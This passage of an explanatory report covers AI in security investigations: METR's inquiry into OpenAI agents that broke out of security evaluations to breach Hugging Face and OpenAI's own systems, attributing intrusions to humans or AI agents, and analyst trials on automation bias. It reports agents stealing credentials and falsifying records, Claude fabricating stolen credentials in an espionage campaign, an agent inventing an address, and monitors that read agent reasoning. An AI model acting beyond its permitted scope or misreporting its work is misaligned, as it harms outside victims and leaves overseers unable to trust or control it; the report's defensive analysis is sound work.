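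Teams in this position could repeat part of the analysis with another company's model, which may have blind spots too but is less likely to have the same ones. They could also mix in transcripts with known misconduct and count how many the agents report. This would give them a figure for recall, which the inquiry's sweeps lacked.

OpenAI did its own review with AI monitors that read agents' reasoning. It reports that its current monitors would have caught the relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors in its review better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, the result is weak evidence of how they would handle a different attack.

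### People with enough time, or AI in six days

METR concludes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written much more useful reports. It also concludes that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

The second conclusion rests mostly on arithmetic. At 100 hours per transcript, 1,300 transcripts would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years. People would skim much of the machine output, but even at ten times that speed, the reading would take more than six working years. Nobody gave people the same task, so the first conclusion is a judgment, but the researchers had seen the errors firsthand and were well placed to make it.

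Together, the two conclusions don't show that people would have done better here. "Enough time" would have meant a large team, whose members would each have read a few transcripts and then had to explain them to one another. Realistically, the three researchers could instead have read a small part of the material closely. They would have understood a few agents well and might have noticed the falsified records sooner, but they could not have counted 700 attackers or traced messages across 1,300 transcripts.

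Human checking was the inquiry's bottleneck because the model could produce analysis faster than three people could read it. More computing would mostly have added unread analysis. According to METR, better instructions helped somewhat. Running fewer sweeps and measuring the recall of each might have helped more. Even with all its checks, METR is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

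### The terms of access

The terms of the inquiry caused some of the time pressure. The original plan allowed two days, and OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. OpenAI also set the period under study. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives this period as 7 to 13 July. It formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

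The inquiry's scope therefore excluded the agents' break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI had investigated it.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers' private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes, but this assurance depends on METR's view of what is important. AI companies had a similar right over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed from that report without any note in the text.

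Critics argue that an inquiry on these terms isn't independent, because the company under investigation sets the scope, supplies the data, can cut the text and decides whether to invite the same people again. The researchers concede that the risk of discouraging companies from calling in outsiders influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

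The terms probably did little to distort the account of AI as an investigator, since OpenAI let the researchers publish a long list of errors made by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells. The terms did much more to limit what the inquiry could establish about the incident.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. For this one, METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and eventually received most of the relevant transcripts. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers, so it could not test whether the agents would do the same again.

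## Attributing an intrusion: which group, and human or AI

METR's researchers knew from the start whose agents they were studying, but a company that has just found an intruder usually has only the traces the intruder left. Its analysts may want to know which group was responsible and, increasingly, whether a person or an AI agent carried out the attack.

### How analysts attribute an attack

Analysts attribute an intrusion mainly by comparing it with earlier ones. They examine the intruder's tools, servers, addresses, choice of targets, and habits such as working hours. Police, intelligence agencies and service providers can add evidence that the victim doesn't have, such as the contents of a seized server.

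A clue is useful only if it fits one suspect better than the others. Suppose that a certain group carries out 5 per cent of attacks on online shops, so the odds against it are 19 to 1 before anyone looks at the evidence. The script sync.ps1 resembles one that turns up in 60 per cent of the group's attacks and 6 per cent of everyone else's, which makes it ten times as likely if the group is responsible. The address 198.51.100.23, which the group used last year, is four times as likely. If the two clues are independent:

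Odds = 1/19 × 10 × 4 ≈ 2.1

Probability = 2.1 / (1 + 2.1) ≈ 68 per cent

If the seller of the script also rents out the server, the address adds no evidence beyond the script, and the probability is only about 34 per cent. Analysts rarely have figures like these, but they still have to judge whether their clues are independent. They usually state their conclusions with low, moderate or high confidence.

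Analysts can often link several intrusions to one operator without knowing who the operator is. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Wiz tied, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations in October and November 2026. The operator used an agentic attack framework, a program that lets AI agents plan and carry out intrusions. IP addresses were almost useless for linking the attacks because nearly every request came through a different one, with more than 220 used against a single target. Wiz relied on signals such as an unusual build of Amazon's Python library and task numbers that kept rising from one victim to the next. For example, if one company's logs stop at task 412 and another's start at 413, the same installation of the framework probably attacked both.

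### When a model repeats published links

Language models are trained on many reports that link malicious programs to groups. Given the name of such a program, a model may just repeat the published attribution. This can be useful, since analysts read the same reports, but it isn't an independent assessment. If the original report was wrong, the model can repeat the mistake, and an analyst may take the answer as confirmation.

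Shared tools make these links less reliable. ARTEX, one of the most common attack frameworks, is open source and has hundreds of modified copies. McCarthy and Ramati warn that ARTEX attacks come from many unrelated operators. Wiz had earlier reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, tried to use it. A model that had learned this link might blame Storm-0940 for any ARTEX attack. Suppose the script in the online shop example became public and turned up in 30 per cent of other groups' attacks. Finding the script would then, on its own, raise the probability only from 5 to about 10 per cent.

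Attackers can also leave another group's traces on purpose, which is called a false flag. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five state-linked groups: the Russian groups APT28, APT29 and APT44, the Chinese group APT41 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. The instructions for each came from the group's public MITRE ATT&CK page. The agents attacked two simulated networks in 20 experiments, while other AI agents defended them.

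All five imitations began in much the same way, by scanning the network, listing its services and guessing passwords. Clear differences appeared only later, in the less protected network, where the agents got further. Between 55 per cent (Lazarus) and 80 per cent (APT29) of the techniques they used there appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. In eight of the ten attacks on that network, they took over Velociraptor, the defenders' tool for managing machines, which wasn't in any of the profiles.

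Balassone and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that individuals can now pass for state groups. The percentages compare each agent only with the group it was imitating, and a match of 80 per cent with APT29 means little if the same attack matches APT28 nearly as well. The agents also used no custom malware and did not try to erase their traces, so an analyst who expected a state group's usual programs might have become suspicious. All the attacks used one model, and the main experiments used one agent program. Still, the results show that techniques alone are a poor basis for attribution, especially early in an attack.

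### Tests of attribution

In the best-known test, *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) took 50 reports from security companies, replaced the names of groups and campaigns with placeholders, and asked models which group was responsible. GPT-4 named the right group in 52 per cent of cases and gave a plausible answer in another 34 per cent. For example, APT35 counted as a plausible answer for a report on MuddyWater because both groups are Iranian. Such an answer may be enough for a diplomat who wants to know the country, but it could send an analyst looking for the wrong malware. In one wrong answer, GPT-4 mistook the Chinese group APT41 for the Russian group APT29, partly because APT29 had been active since 2012.

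GPT-4 named the right group for 18 of the 31 reports from before its training data ended (58 per cent) and 8 of the 19 later ones (42 per cent). Alam and colleagues think memorization explains part of the difference, but with so few reports, a gap that large could easily be due to chance. Gemini 1.5 named the right group more often in the newer reports than in the older ones.

In *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), a later test from much the same team, models had to name the groups behind the attacks described in 100 reports. GPT-5 first rewrote each report as a list of facts about what "they" did, and people then checked the lists for giveaways such as "the Russian GRU hacking group". GPT-5 did best on the test but was right only 39 per cent of the time. It scored 92 per cent on multiple-choice questions about the field and 76 per cent on matching attacks to MITRE ATT&CK techniques,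 so lack of general knowledge doesn't explain the low score.

With web search, GPT-5 reached 63 per cent. The questions are based on published reports, and some contain very specific clues. One includes the names of three malware families and several of the attackers' web addresses, any of which could lead to a report that names APT41. The rewording makes the original reports harder to find but leaves such names in place. Searching is a normal part of an analyst's work, but after a new attack there may be no report to find. The score without search, 39 per cent, is therefore the better guide to new cases, although GPT-5 may have seen some of the reports in training.

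Extra training can greatly improve a model's ability to identify attackers. In *CyLens* (2025), GPT-4o identified the attacker 40 per cent of the time, while two small models trained for threat research reached 80 and 84 per cent. The smaller one has only about a billion parameters and is unlikely to reason better than GPT-4o, so most of its lead probably comes from having learned which groups use which tools. That knowledge helps with familiar groups but could mislead an analyst when another attacker imitates them.

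*AURA* (2025) turned off web search to keep the models from looking up answers, though this doesn't remove what they learned in training. It also scored each model's two most likely groups, because deception and overlapping methods often prevent a definite answer. Two candidates are useful to an analyst who is still investigating, as long as the final report doesn't present the first one as fact.

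*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests work closer to an analyst's job. Models sort 488 articles by relevance, follow leads through 55 web pages and write a report that includes an attribution and a level of confidence. According to the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), the models sorted articles adequately, but none handled complex attribution to a standard acceptable to analysts. The survey mentions GPT-4-class models among those tested, so newer ones may do better.

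None of these tests uses raw logs from an unpublished intrusion. They mostly start from text in which someone has already picked out the important evidence and often decided who was responsible. CTIBench and AthenaBench treat that decision as the correct answer, so a model loses marks for disagreeing with a security company even when the company was wrong. A better test would use unpublished cases in which a confession or a seized server later established who was responsible, and it would include planted evidence. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) treats detecting false flags as a separate task and gives one example, in which someone plants text that imitates another group's tools.

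### Signs of an AI operator

Whether an AI agent ran an attack is a separate question from who was responsible, and the attribution tests don't cover it. AI involvement is often a matter of degree. A person may write every command, ask a model for a script, or choose a target and leave the rest to an agent.

#### Speed

Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* describes an intrusion into Amazon's cloud service that involved CyberStrikeAI, another agentic attack framework. The intruder used eight identities in four accounts over 16 days. The calls in the title are requests from a program to the cloud service, and they arrived about 2.5 milliseconds apart:

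141 / 56 ≈ 2.5

No person can type that fast, but a language model couldn't have read each result and written the next request in that time either. Ordinary code almost certainly sent the burst, though an agent may have started it. Speed is good evidence of automation but weak evidence that a language model was involved. Such bursts can also be harmless. Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource*, a guide to one of its detection rules, warns that inventory, monitoring and security tools also make rapid series of calls.

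The time between bursts may be more informative. If an unexpected error follows one burst and the next burst is a sensible response to it, something has read the error and changed the plan. A fixed script could respond this way only if its author had foreseen the error. A person could also do it, so to distinguish an AI from a person, an analyst would check whether the behaviour occurs on many machines at once or continues for days without a break. Several people working in shifts could produce the same pattern.

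#### Labels and invented values

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that agents often use standard tools but leave distinctive traces. In the campaign that Wiz tracked, the agents labelled their own work, so the logs contained browser names such as "pentest-recon" and machine and workspace names that began with "pentest". These labels and the rising task numbers are much clearer signs of an agent framework than speed is.

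These labels are also easy to fake. A person could copy them to make an attack look like the work of one of ARTEX's many users. An authorised security test might leave similar labels, since "pentest" is short for penetration test. A model that treats "pentest" as proof of permission would make the same mistake as the models that were misled by false claims of authority planted in logs.

Invented values point more specifically to a language model. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes a case, investigated by the security company Sysdig, in which the attacker's script tried to reach Amazon accounts that didn't exist, including one numbered 123456789012. The researchers took this as a sign of AI, but Amazon uses the same number as an example in its documentation, so a careless person could have copied it. Even if a model invented the number,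 that shows only that it helped write the script, not that it ran the attack.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a clearer case. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated results, for example by claiming to have stolen credentials that didn't work. Anthropic could see this because it had the model's side of the exchange. A victim would have seen only failed logins, which look much like ordinary password guessing. The report gave outsiders no indicators of compromise for checking the attribution.

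#### Recovered sessions

The best evidence of what an AI agent did is the record of its own session. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* analyses more than 1,000 sessions from a server that an attacker had taken over and used to break into at least 14 companies. Before cleaning the machine, the server's owner copied the attacker's files, which included the prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning.

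In the sessions, the attacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected data, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The breached companies' logs might have suggested a skilled intruder. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that the sessions also revealed the attacker's identity and location, in Addis Ababa.

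The copy of Claude used in the attacks had belonged to a software developer whose server was compromised on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later, someone copied the whole installation to another server, and the session history contained both the developer's website projects and the attacks. An investigator who checked only who owned the installation could have blamed the developer. OALABS separated the developer's work from the attacks by putting the sessions in chronological order.

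OALABS had Claude build a program to sort the sessions, and Claude's safeguards blocked the work several times. The attacker, who described the break-ins as authorised security tests, had been blocked only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, nine times by Claude and once by Codex.

Investigators can't count on finding such records, and the ones they find come mostly from careless attackers, who seem to be common. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos group studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online. McCarthy and Ramati write that ARTEX's control panel was open to the internet by default, often with its standard password unchanged. In one case, Wiz could compare what the victim recorded with the operator's leaked logs. More such pairs would make good test material, because the operator's logs would show which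 conclusions drawn from the victim's records were right.

A skilled attacker could forge a session too. Writing false reasoning is easy, but it has to match the times and commands in the victim's logs. The attacker would know most of these, so investigators should also look for records the attacker couldn't change, such as the model provider's.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

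Hugging Face could not name the model behind the attack in its first report, on 16 July, even though it had logs from the attackers' outside base. According to Schneier, the company later matched some of the recovered actions to submissions in an AI evaluation. This suggests that someone was testing a model, but it doesn't identify who, because many organisations test models.

OpenAI made the connection from its own records, partly by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. After the first report came out, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI was also affected. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had attacked its internal software store and traced the attack to its own security evaluations. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke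 some credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

A better model could have found the credentials in Hugging Face's logs sooner, but it could not have found the matching list there, because OpenAI held it. Victims could seek this kind of evidence deliberately by sending AI companies the stolen credentials, addresses and exact times from their logs, which the companies could then search for in their own records. This works only if the attacker used a hosted model, since nobody else has a record of an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machines.

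The case also shows how hard it is to infer intent. The agents stole credentials and spread through servers as criminals would, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Dalton as expecting attackers to use groups of agents this way deliberately. The victim's logs from a deliberate attack could look much the same, but the right response would be very different, because a company can ask an AI laboratory to stop a runaway test and can't expect the same help from a hostile group.

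### Attribution is slower than the attack

The agents took over several groups of Hugging Face's servers in less than a day, but OpenAI did not identify itself as the source until a week after the agents had lost access. Language models sped up the analysis of Hugging Face's logs, but not the discovery of evidence at another company.

Attackers' models have since become more capable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models took over a simulated company network in every completed run without human help. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents in the July attack, had never taken it over. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

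The test had no active defenders, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows that the models can break through a hardened network, but not that they could do so while a SOC was trying to stop them.

The experiments by Balassone and colleagues did include defenders, though the attacking model was older. The AI defenders had 30 minutes to prepare, but on the less protected network they still lost at least two machines every time. One defender noticed the attack after eight minutes but still lost all 12 machines. On the other network, which had strict barriers between its parts, nine of the ten attackers failed to take control of any machines, and the tenth got through only after the defender's session had ended. Changing the default passwords on security tools before the attack helped more than detecting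 it quickly.

A team can use both of these defences, and revoke stolen credentials, without knowing who the attacker is. It can therefore contain an attack first and attribute it later, as long as it keeps the original logs and copies of affected disks. Rebuilding servers without keeping copies may destroy the only records that could identify the attacker.

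## Working analysts: trials, field studies and professional rules

In most SOCs, a person still decides whether to close an alert or disconnect a machine, even when a model has done much of the investigation. Teams count on that person to catch the model's mistakes. How well this works depends on what analysts do after they see the model's answer.

### Vendors' figures on speed

Most of the early figures measure time. Google (2024) reported that its staff wrote incident summaries 51 per cent faster with generative AI, and that the summaries were better. Microsoft ran randomised trials of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security teams, and then studied customers' live operations. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), which reports the live study, measured the time between an analyst first opening an incident and someone marking it as resolved. An incident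 also counts as resolved when an analyst wrongly dismisses a real attack, which probably takes less time than investigating it. A tool could therefore shorten the measured time while making the company less safe.

### A trial with deliberate mistakes

A later Microsoft trial did measure missed attacks. For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 outside security analysts to classify emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. A control group of 52 worked alone. A second group of 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent. The other 59 got the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but didn't know that an AI had ordered them. Microsoft paid participants up to $85 each, depending on their speed and accuracy.

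The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible explanation. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails included one attack that the agent called harmless and one harmless email that it called malicious. The table shows how often analysts reached the right answer, in per cent:

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts working alone |
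|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Right | 88 | 82 |
| Harmless | Right | 86 | 65 |
| Harmless | Wrong | 46 | 52 |
| Malicious | Wrong | 54 | 83 |

False all-clears reduced analysts' accuracy the most. Analysts who saw one missed the attack 46 per cent of the time (about 26 of 56), compared with 17 per cent (about 9 of 52) for those working alone, a gap too large to attribute to chance. False alarms made little difference, since analysts working alone also called about half of those emails malicious.

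Bono concludes that analysts don't simply approve the agent's alarms, and that they shouldn't spend time on emails it judges harmless because they mostly agree with those judgments. The product already closes those emails and shows analysts only the rest. Analysts using it found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, and 83 per cent of that gain came from the shorter queue.

But when the agent wrongly marked a malicious email as harmless, analysts who saw that verdict still caught the attack 54 per cent of the time. They would catch none if the product hid those emails. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent has a precision and recall of 80 per cent, which is close to Microsoft's own measurements. It would mark 880 emails as harmless, including 24 attacks. At the trial's pace of about 1.8 minutes per harmless email, checking all 880 would take about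 26 hours and uncover about 13 of the 24 attacks. (Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but the totals add up only if they are minutes.) Two hours per attack is a lot for a busy team, though it costs much less than a break-in.

The trial's headline result, a 77 per cent higher F1 score, assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. If the agent finds 80 per cent of attacks and analysts confirm 88 per cent of those, the share they find together is:

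0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 0.70

The control group found 79 per cent. After Bono adjusted for experience, the gap shrank to 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The trial therefore neither shows nor rules out that the agent makes a team miss more attacks, so Bono goes too far in concluding that the extra speed doesn't reduce protection. The unfavourable figure on false all-clears is more credible because he works for the company that sells the agent.

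*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested a different kind of AI aid, which directs analysts to the relevant features of an intrusion alert. With a single round of guidance, accuracy rose from 65.4 to 86.5 per cent and the time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. In an iterative mode, accuracy was no better than without the aid. The percentages appear to come from only 13 participants and four alerts per mode, so the results are tentative, but they suggest that more interaction with an aid doesn't necessarily help.

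### What analysts ask for, and what they override

Outside trials, analysts choose when to use a model. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 over ten months. In 31 per cent of the questions, analysts wanted help with a command, usually to find out what it did. Another 22 per cent were about writing and editing, and 11 per cent were about code. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the project, stresses in its summary, *AI cybersecurity study*, that analysts preferred evidence and context that helped them make their own decisions.

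The analysts had little alternative, because GPT-4 was in a poor position to judge an incident. It had no access to the company's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. The researchers didn't assess whether its answers were right.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report. Two of the researchers worked in a university's security operations center for 14 months and built the agent. Six experienced analysts then used it voluntarily on 108 tickets, each the record of an alert. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the work.

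The analysts kept at least part of the agent's text in 98 tickets, but they agreed with its verdict in only 72 and kept its recommendation in 74. Local knowledge explains many of these disagreements. In 15 tickets, the agent was unsure about a tunnel, a connection that can make a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts closed these tickets as harmless because students at the university often set up such tunnels.

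Nearly all the analysts' changes were to harmless. Of the agent's 40 "uncertain" verdicts, they changed 26 to harmless and only 2 to malicious. They also changed seven "malicious" verdicts to harmless. The published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts. All 38 may have been right, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study couldn't detect an attack that both the agent and the analyst had missed. Banstola and colleagues take the corrections as a sign that the analysts didn't trust the agent too much. That is fair for its alarms, but the study provides almost no evidence about attacks that the agent called harmless, the type of mistake that did the most harm in Microsoft's trial.

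At first, analysts used the agent on only three tickets in more than four weeks. They wouldn't accept a written statement that a lookup had found something. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each result. The model couldn't have made up these screenshots because it could only write text. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts used the agent on 47.9 per cent of all tickets. Screenshots make it much easier to check what the agent found, but there are none for searches it never ran.

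The agent also invented a suspicious web address in one ticket, which the analyst discovered by asking where it came from. In 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty. The analyst often had good reason to be more confident, but a colleague who later reopened the case wouldn't know there had been any doubt.

The three heaviest users said the agent saved them time. The researchers estimated the saving at 30 to 50 per cent, but they had no measured times for work without the agent. One of the three users had estimated that, without the agent, a routine ticket took 8 minutes and a complex one 20 to 30. With the agent, that user took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket.

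### What practitioners refuse to delegate

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, mostly in Western Europe. The practitioners valued language models for writing reports and summarising threat news. Most didn't want to hand over core decisions, such as those in attack detection and incident analysis. One manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft because it lacked the information that they were routine.

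The practitioners rated over-reliance as the biggest of five risks, above invented information. A few admitted that they didn't always check a model's answers. The same manager described how people can stop checking without ever deciding to. The tool works well, so someone skips one review, then another, and eventually the model is making the decisions. Some also argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which is a problem because junior staff are supposed to benefit most from its help.

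A majority wanted models to err on the side of false alarms. Bono's results give this some support, since false alarms misled analysts much less than false all-clears did. But a model that raises 80 false alarms for every real attack will exhaust the people who have to check them.

### Automation bias

Psychologists call this problem automation bias and have long studied it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information, and cites evidence from aviation and medical diagnosis. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid didn't flag.

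Analysts in Microsoft's trial had the attack in front of them, but a summary can leave it out. Suppose a model summarises the break-in at the online shop and every sentence is true, but the summary omits the connection from FILE1. A reviewer who checked each sentence against the log entry it cites would find no mistakes. To notice the omission, the reviewer would have to search the logs again, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

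According to Banstola and colleagues, research by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents found that fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help took less effort and were easier to read. Analysts who help write a summary have to look at the evidence, so they are more likely to notice a gap than those who only approve the finished text.

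How a team organises its reviews can therefore matter as much as whether it has them. Suppose a model labels 20 of 100 attacks harmless. Reviewers who did as well as Microsoft's control group would miss 3 or 4 of the 20. Reviewers who had seen the model's verdicts would miss about 9, and reviewers who saw only its alarms would miss all 20.

*Trusting the Tool* also summarises what reduces over-reliance. Explanations can make it worse, but they help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. It helps if people make their own decision before they see the AI's. A SOC could have its analysts do this for a random share of alerts, including ones the model would close, and would then also learn roughly how many attacks the model misses. Reviewers can find events missing from a summary by checking it against random entries from the original log, as METR's researchers did with the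 attackers' messages.

### Rules for forensics and incident response

Many investigators adopted AI before their profession had rules for it. Magnet Forensics, a forensic software company, reports in *Why human validation matters* that 68 per cent of surveyed professionals in digital forensics and incident response said they used AI in investigations, up from 20 per cent two years earlier.

SANS published a separate framework for each field in 2026 and explains both in *Why AI Confidence Is Not Validation* (The Hacker News, 2026). People have the final authority at every phase in both, but the standard of checking differs.

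#### Evidence for a court

Digital forensics often produces evidence for a court. Under SANS's approach, an examiner must confirm each AI finding in the source file. If a tool reports that someone visited a website and cites Chrome's history database, the examiner checks the database. A high confidence score doesn't count as validation. The examiner must also record which tool produced the finding and, for a general-purpose model, the exact version. One examiner testified two years after an investigation, and by then a new tool existed that would have helped with the log files. Without a clear record, the opposing lawyer could have attacked the evidence because the investigation hadn't used that tool.

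Sleuth Kit Labs' *SANS vs SKL DFIR AI Frameworks* reports that the SANS forensics framework divides an investigation into six phases, from identification to reporting, and rates AI in each as recommended, optional or never to be used. The framework recommends AI for triage. Sleuth Kit Labs, which makes forensic software, thinks an examiner also needs to know what the AI did to the data. In an entry to a forensics contest, an AI tool misread data from a drone, and Claude read them correctly only after the company supplied more data. An examiner who knew only that the tool had helped with triage wouldn't know to check how it had read the drone data.

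The framework follows the best practices of the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE). SWGDE allows examiners to depart from those practices, but they should thoroughly document the situation, their actions and the results.

#### A decision to isolate a machine

The incident response framework, which follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, also calls for validation and human decisions, according to the SANS Institute's summary. But SANS gives responders more latitude because they need to know quickly what happened and nobody will examine every detail of their work.

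The different standards make sense because the decisions have different consequences. If there is a 30 per cent chance that an intruder controls WEB2, disconnecting it for an hour is reasonable, and the company can reconnect it if the suspicion is wrong. A 30 per cent chance that a particular employee stole the payroll files is far too low for a court. The employee could lose their job or their liberty, and their own expert may repeat the analysis. A language model can give a different answer when the analysis is repeated, so the examiner needs a finding that someone can reproduce without it.

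Protocol SIFT, an experimental project from the SANS Institute, limits the language model to helping choose and run forensic tools. Conventional programs produce all the analytical results, and the investigator interprets them.

### Letting tools act without approval

Supporters of automatic response argue that attacks have become too fast for human approval. The SANS Institute, drawing on research by MIT and the security companies Horizon3 and CrowdStrike, estimates that AI attackers gain extra privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as people. In SC Media UK's *How AI Changes Incident Response*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig describes JADEPUFFER, an attack in which someone directed an AI agent at a vulnerable target and left it to work alone. The agent stole credentials, destroyed a database and wrote the ransom note. If an analyst takes half an hour to approve a response,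 such an attack may already have done most of its damage.

Some practitioners already accept this argument. One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought that delay was riskier than a mistake, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had automated part of the response to certain alerts, such as those raised when an account logs in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

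Automatic containment can be worthwhile even with a fairly inaccurate model. In the example of 1,000 alerts, the model raised 67 alarms, of which 18 were real. If a tool isolated one machine for each alarm, it would respond to 18 attacks and needlessly disconnect 49 machines:

49 / 18 ≈ 2.7

If every isolation stopped an attack, the policy would be worthwhile as long as stopping an attack saved more than 2.7 times the cost of a needless disconnection. This is almost certainly true for an office laptop.

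Opponents of automatic response reply that many machines are more critical than office laptops. The manager whose model flagged the backups also warned that a wrong decision could isolate a critical server or block a business partner. A tool that made the same mistake about backups could cut off the company's backup system every night. Attackers could also exploit automatic response, since text planted in a log can trigger an agent's actions. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a wrong decision. One security chief asked whether it would be the analyst, the manager or the vendor, and expected customers to demand an answer.

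In Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations*, a researcher named Hammar calls fully autonomous incident response unrealistic in the next few years because networks, attacks and regulations differ so much between organisations. This is a good argument against automating the whole response, but a much weaker one against automating a single action such as locking an account. SANS supports a contest for building autonomous response agents, although its framework leaves final authority with people.

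The Hugging Face intrusion is weaker evidence for automatic response than it seems. The alert's priority was too low, so a tool that acted only on serious alerts would have done nothing. If the alert had paged someone, that person would have had hours to respond.

Automating only some containment is a middle course, in line with NIST's incident response guide. A cautious team could let a tool lock single accounts and isolate ordinary computers, but require approval for servers. It could also have the tool alert a person each time it acts, and limit its actions per hour so that one mistake or planted instruction can't shut down the whole company.

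Automatic containment is safer in one respect than automatic closing of alerts, though many teams may find automatic closing easier to accept. Someone whose computer loses its connection will usually complain, so the team soon learns of the mistake, whereas people rarely look again at a closed alert.
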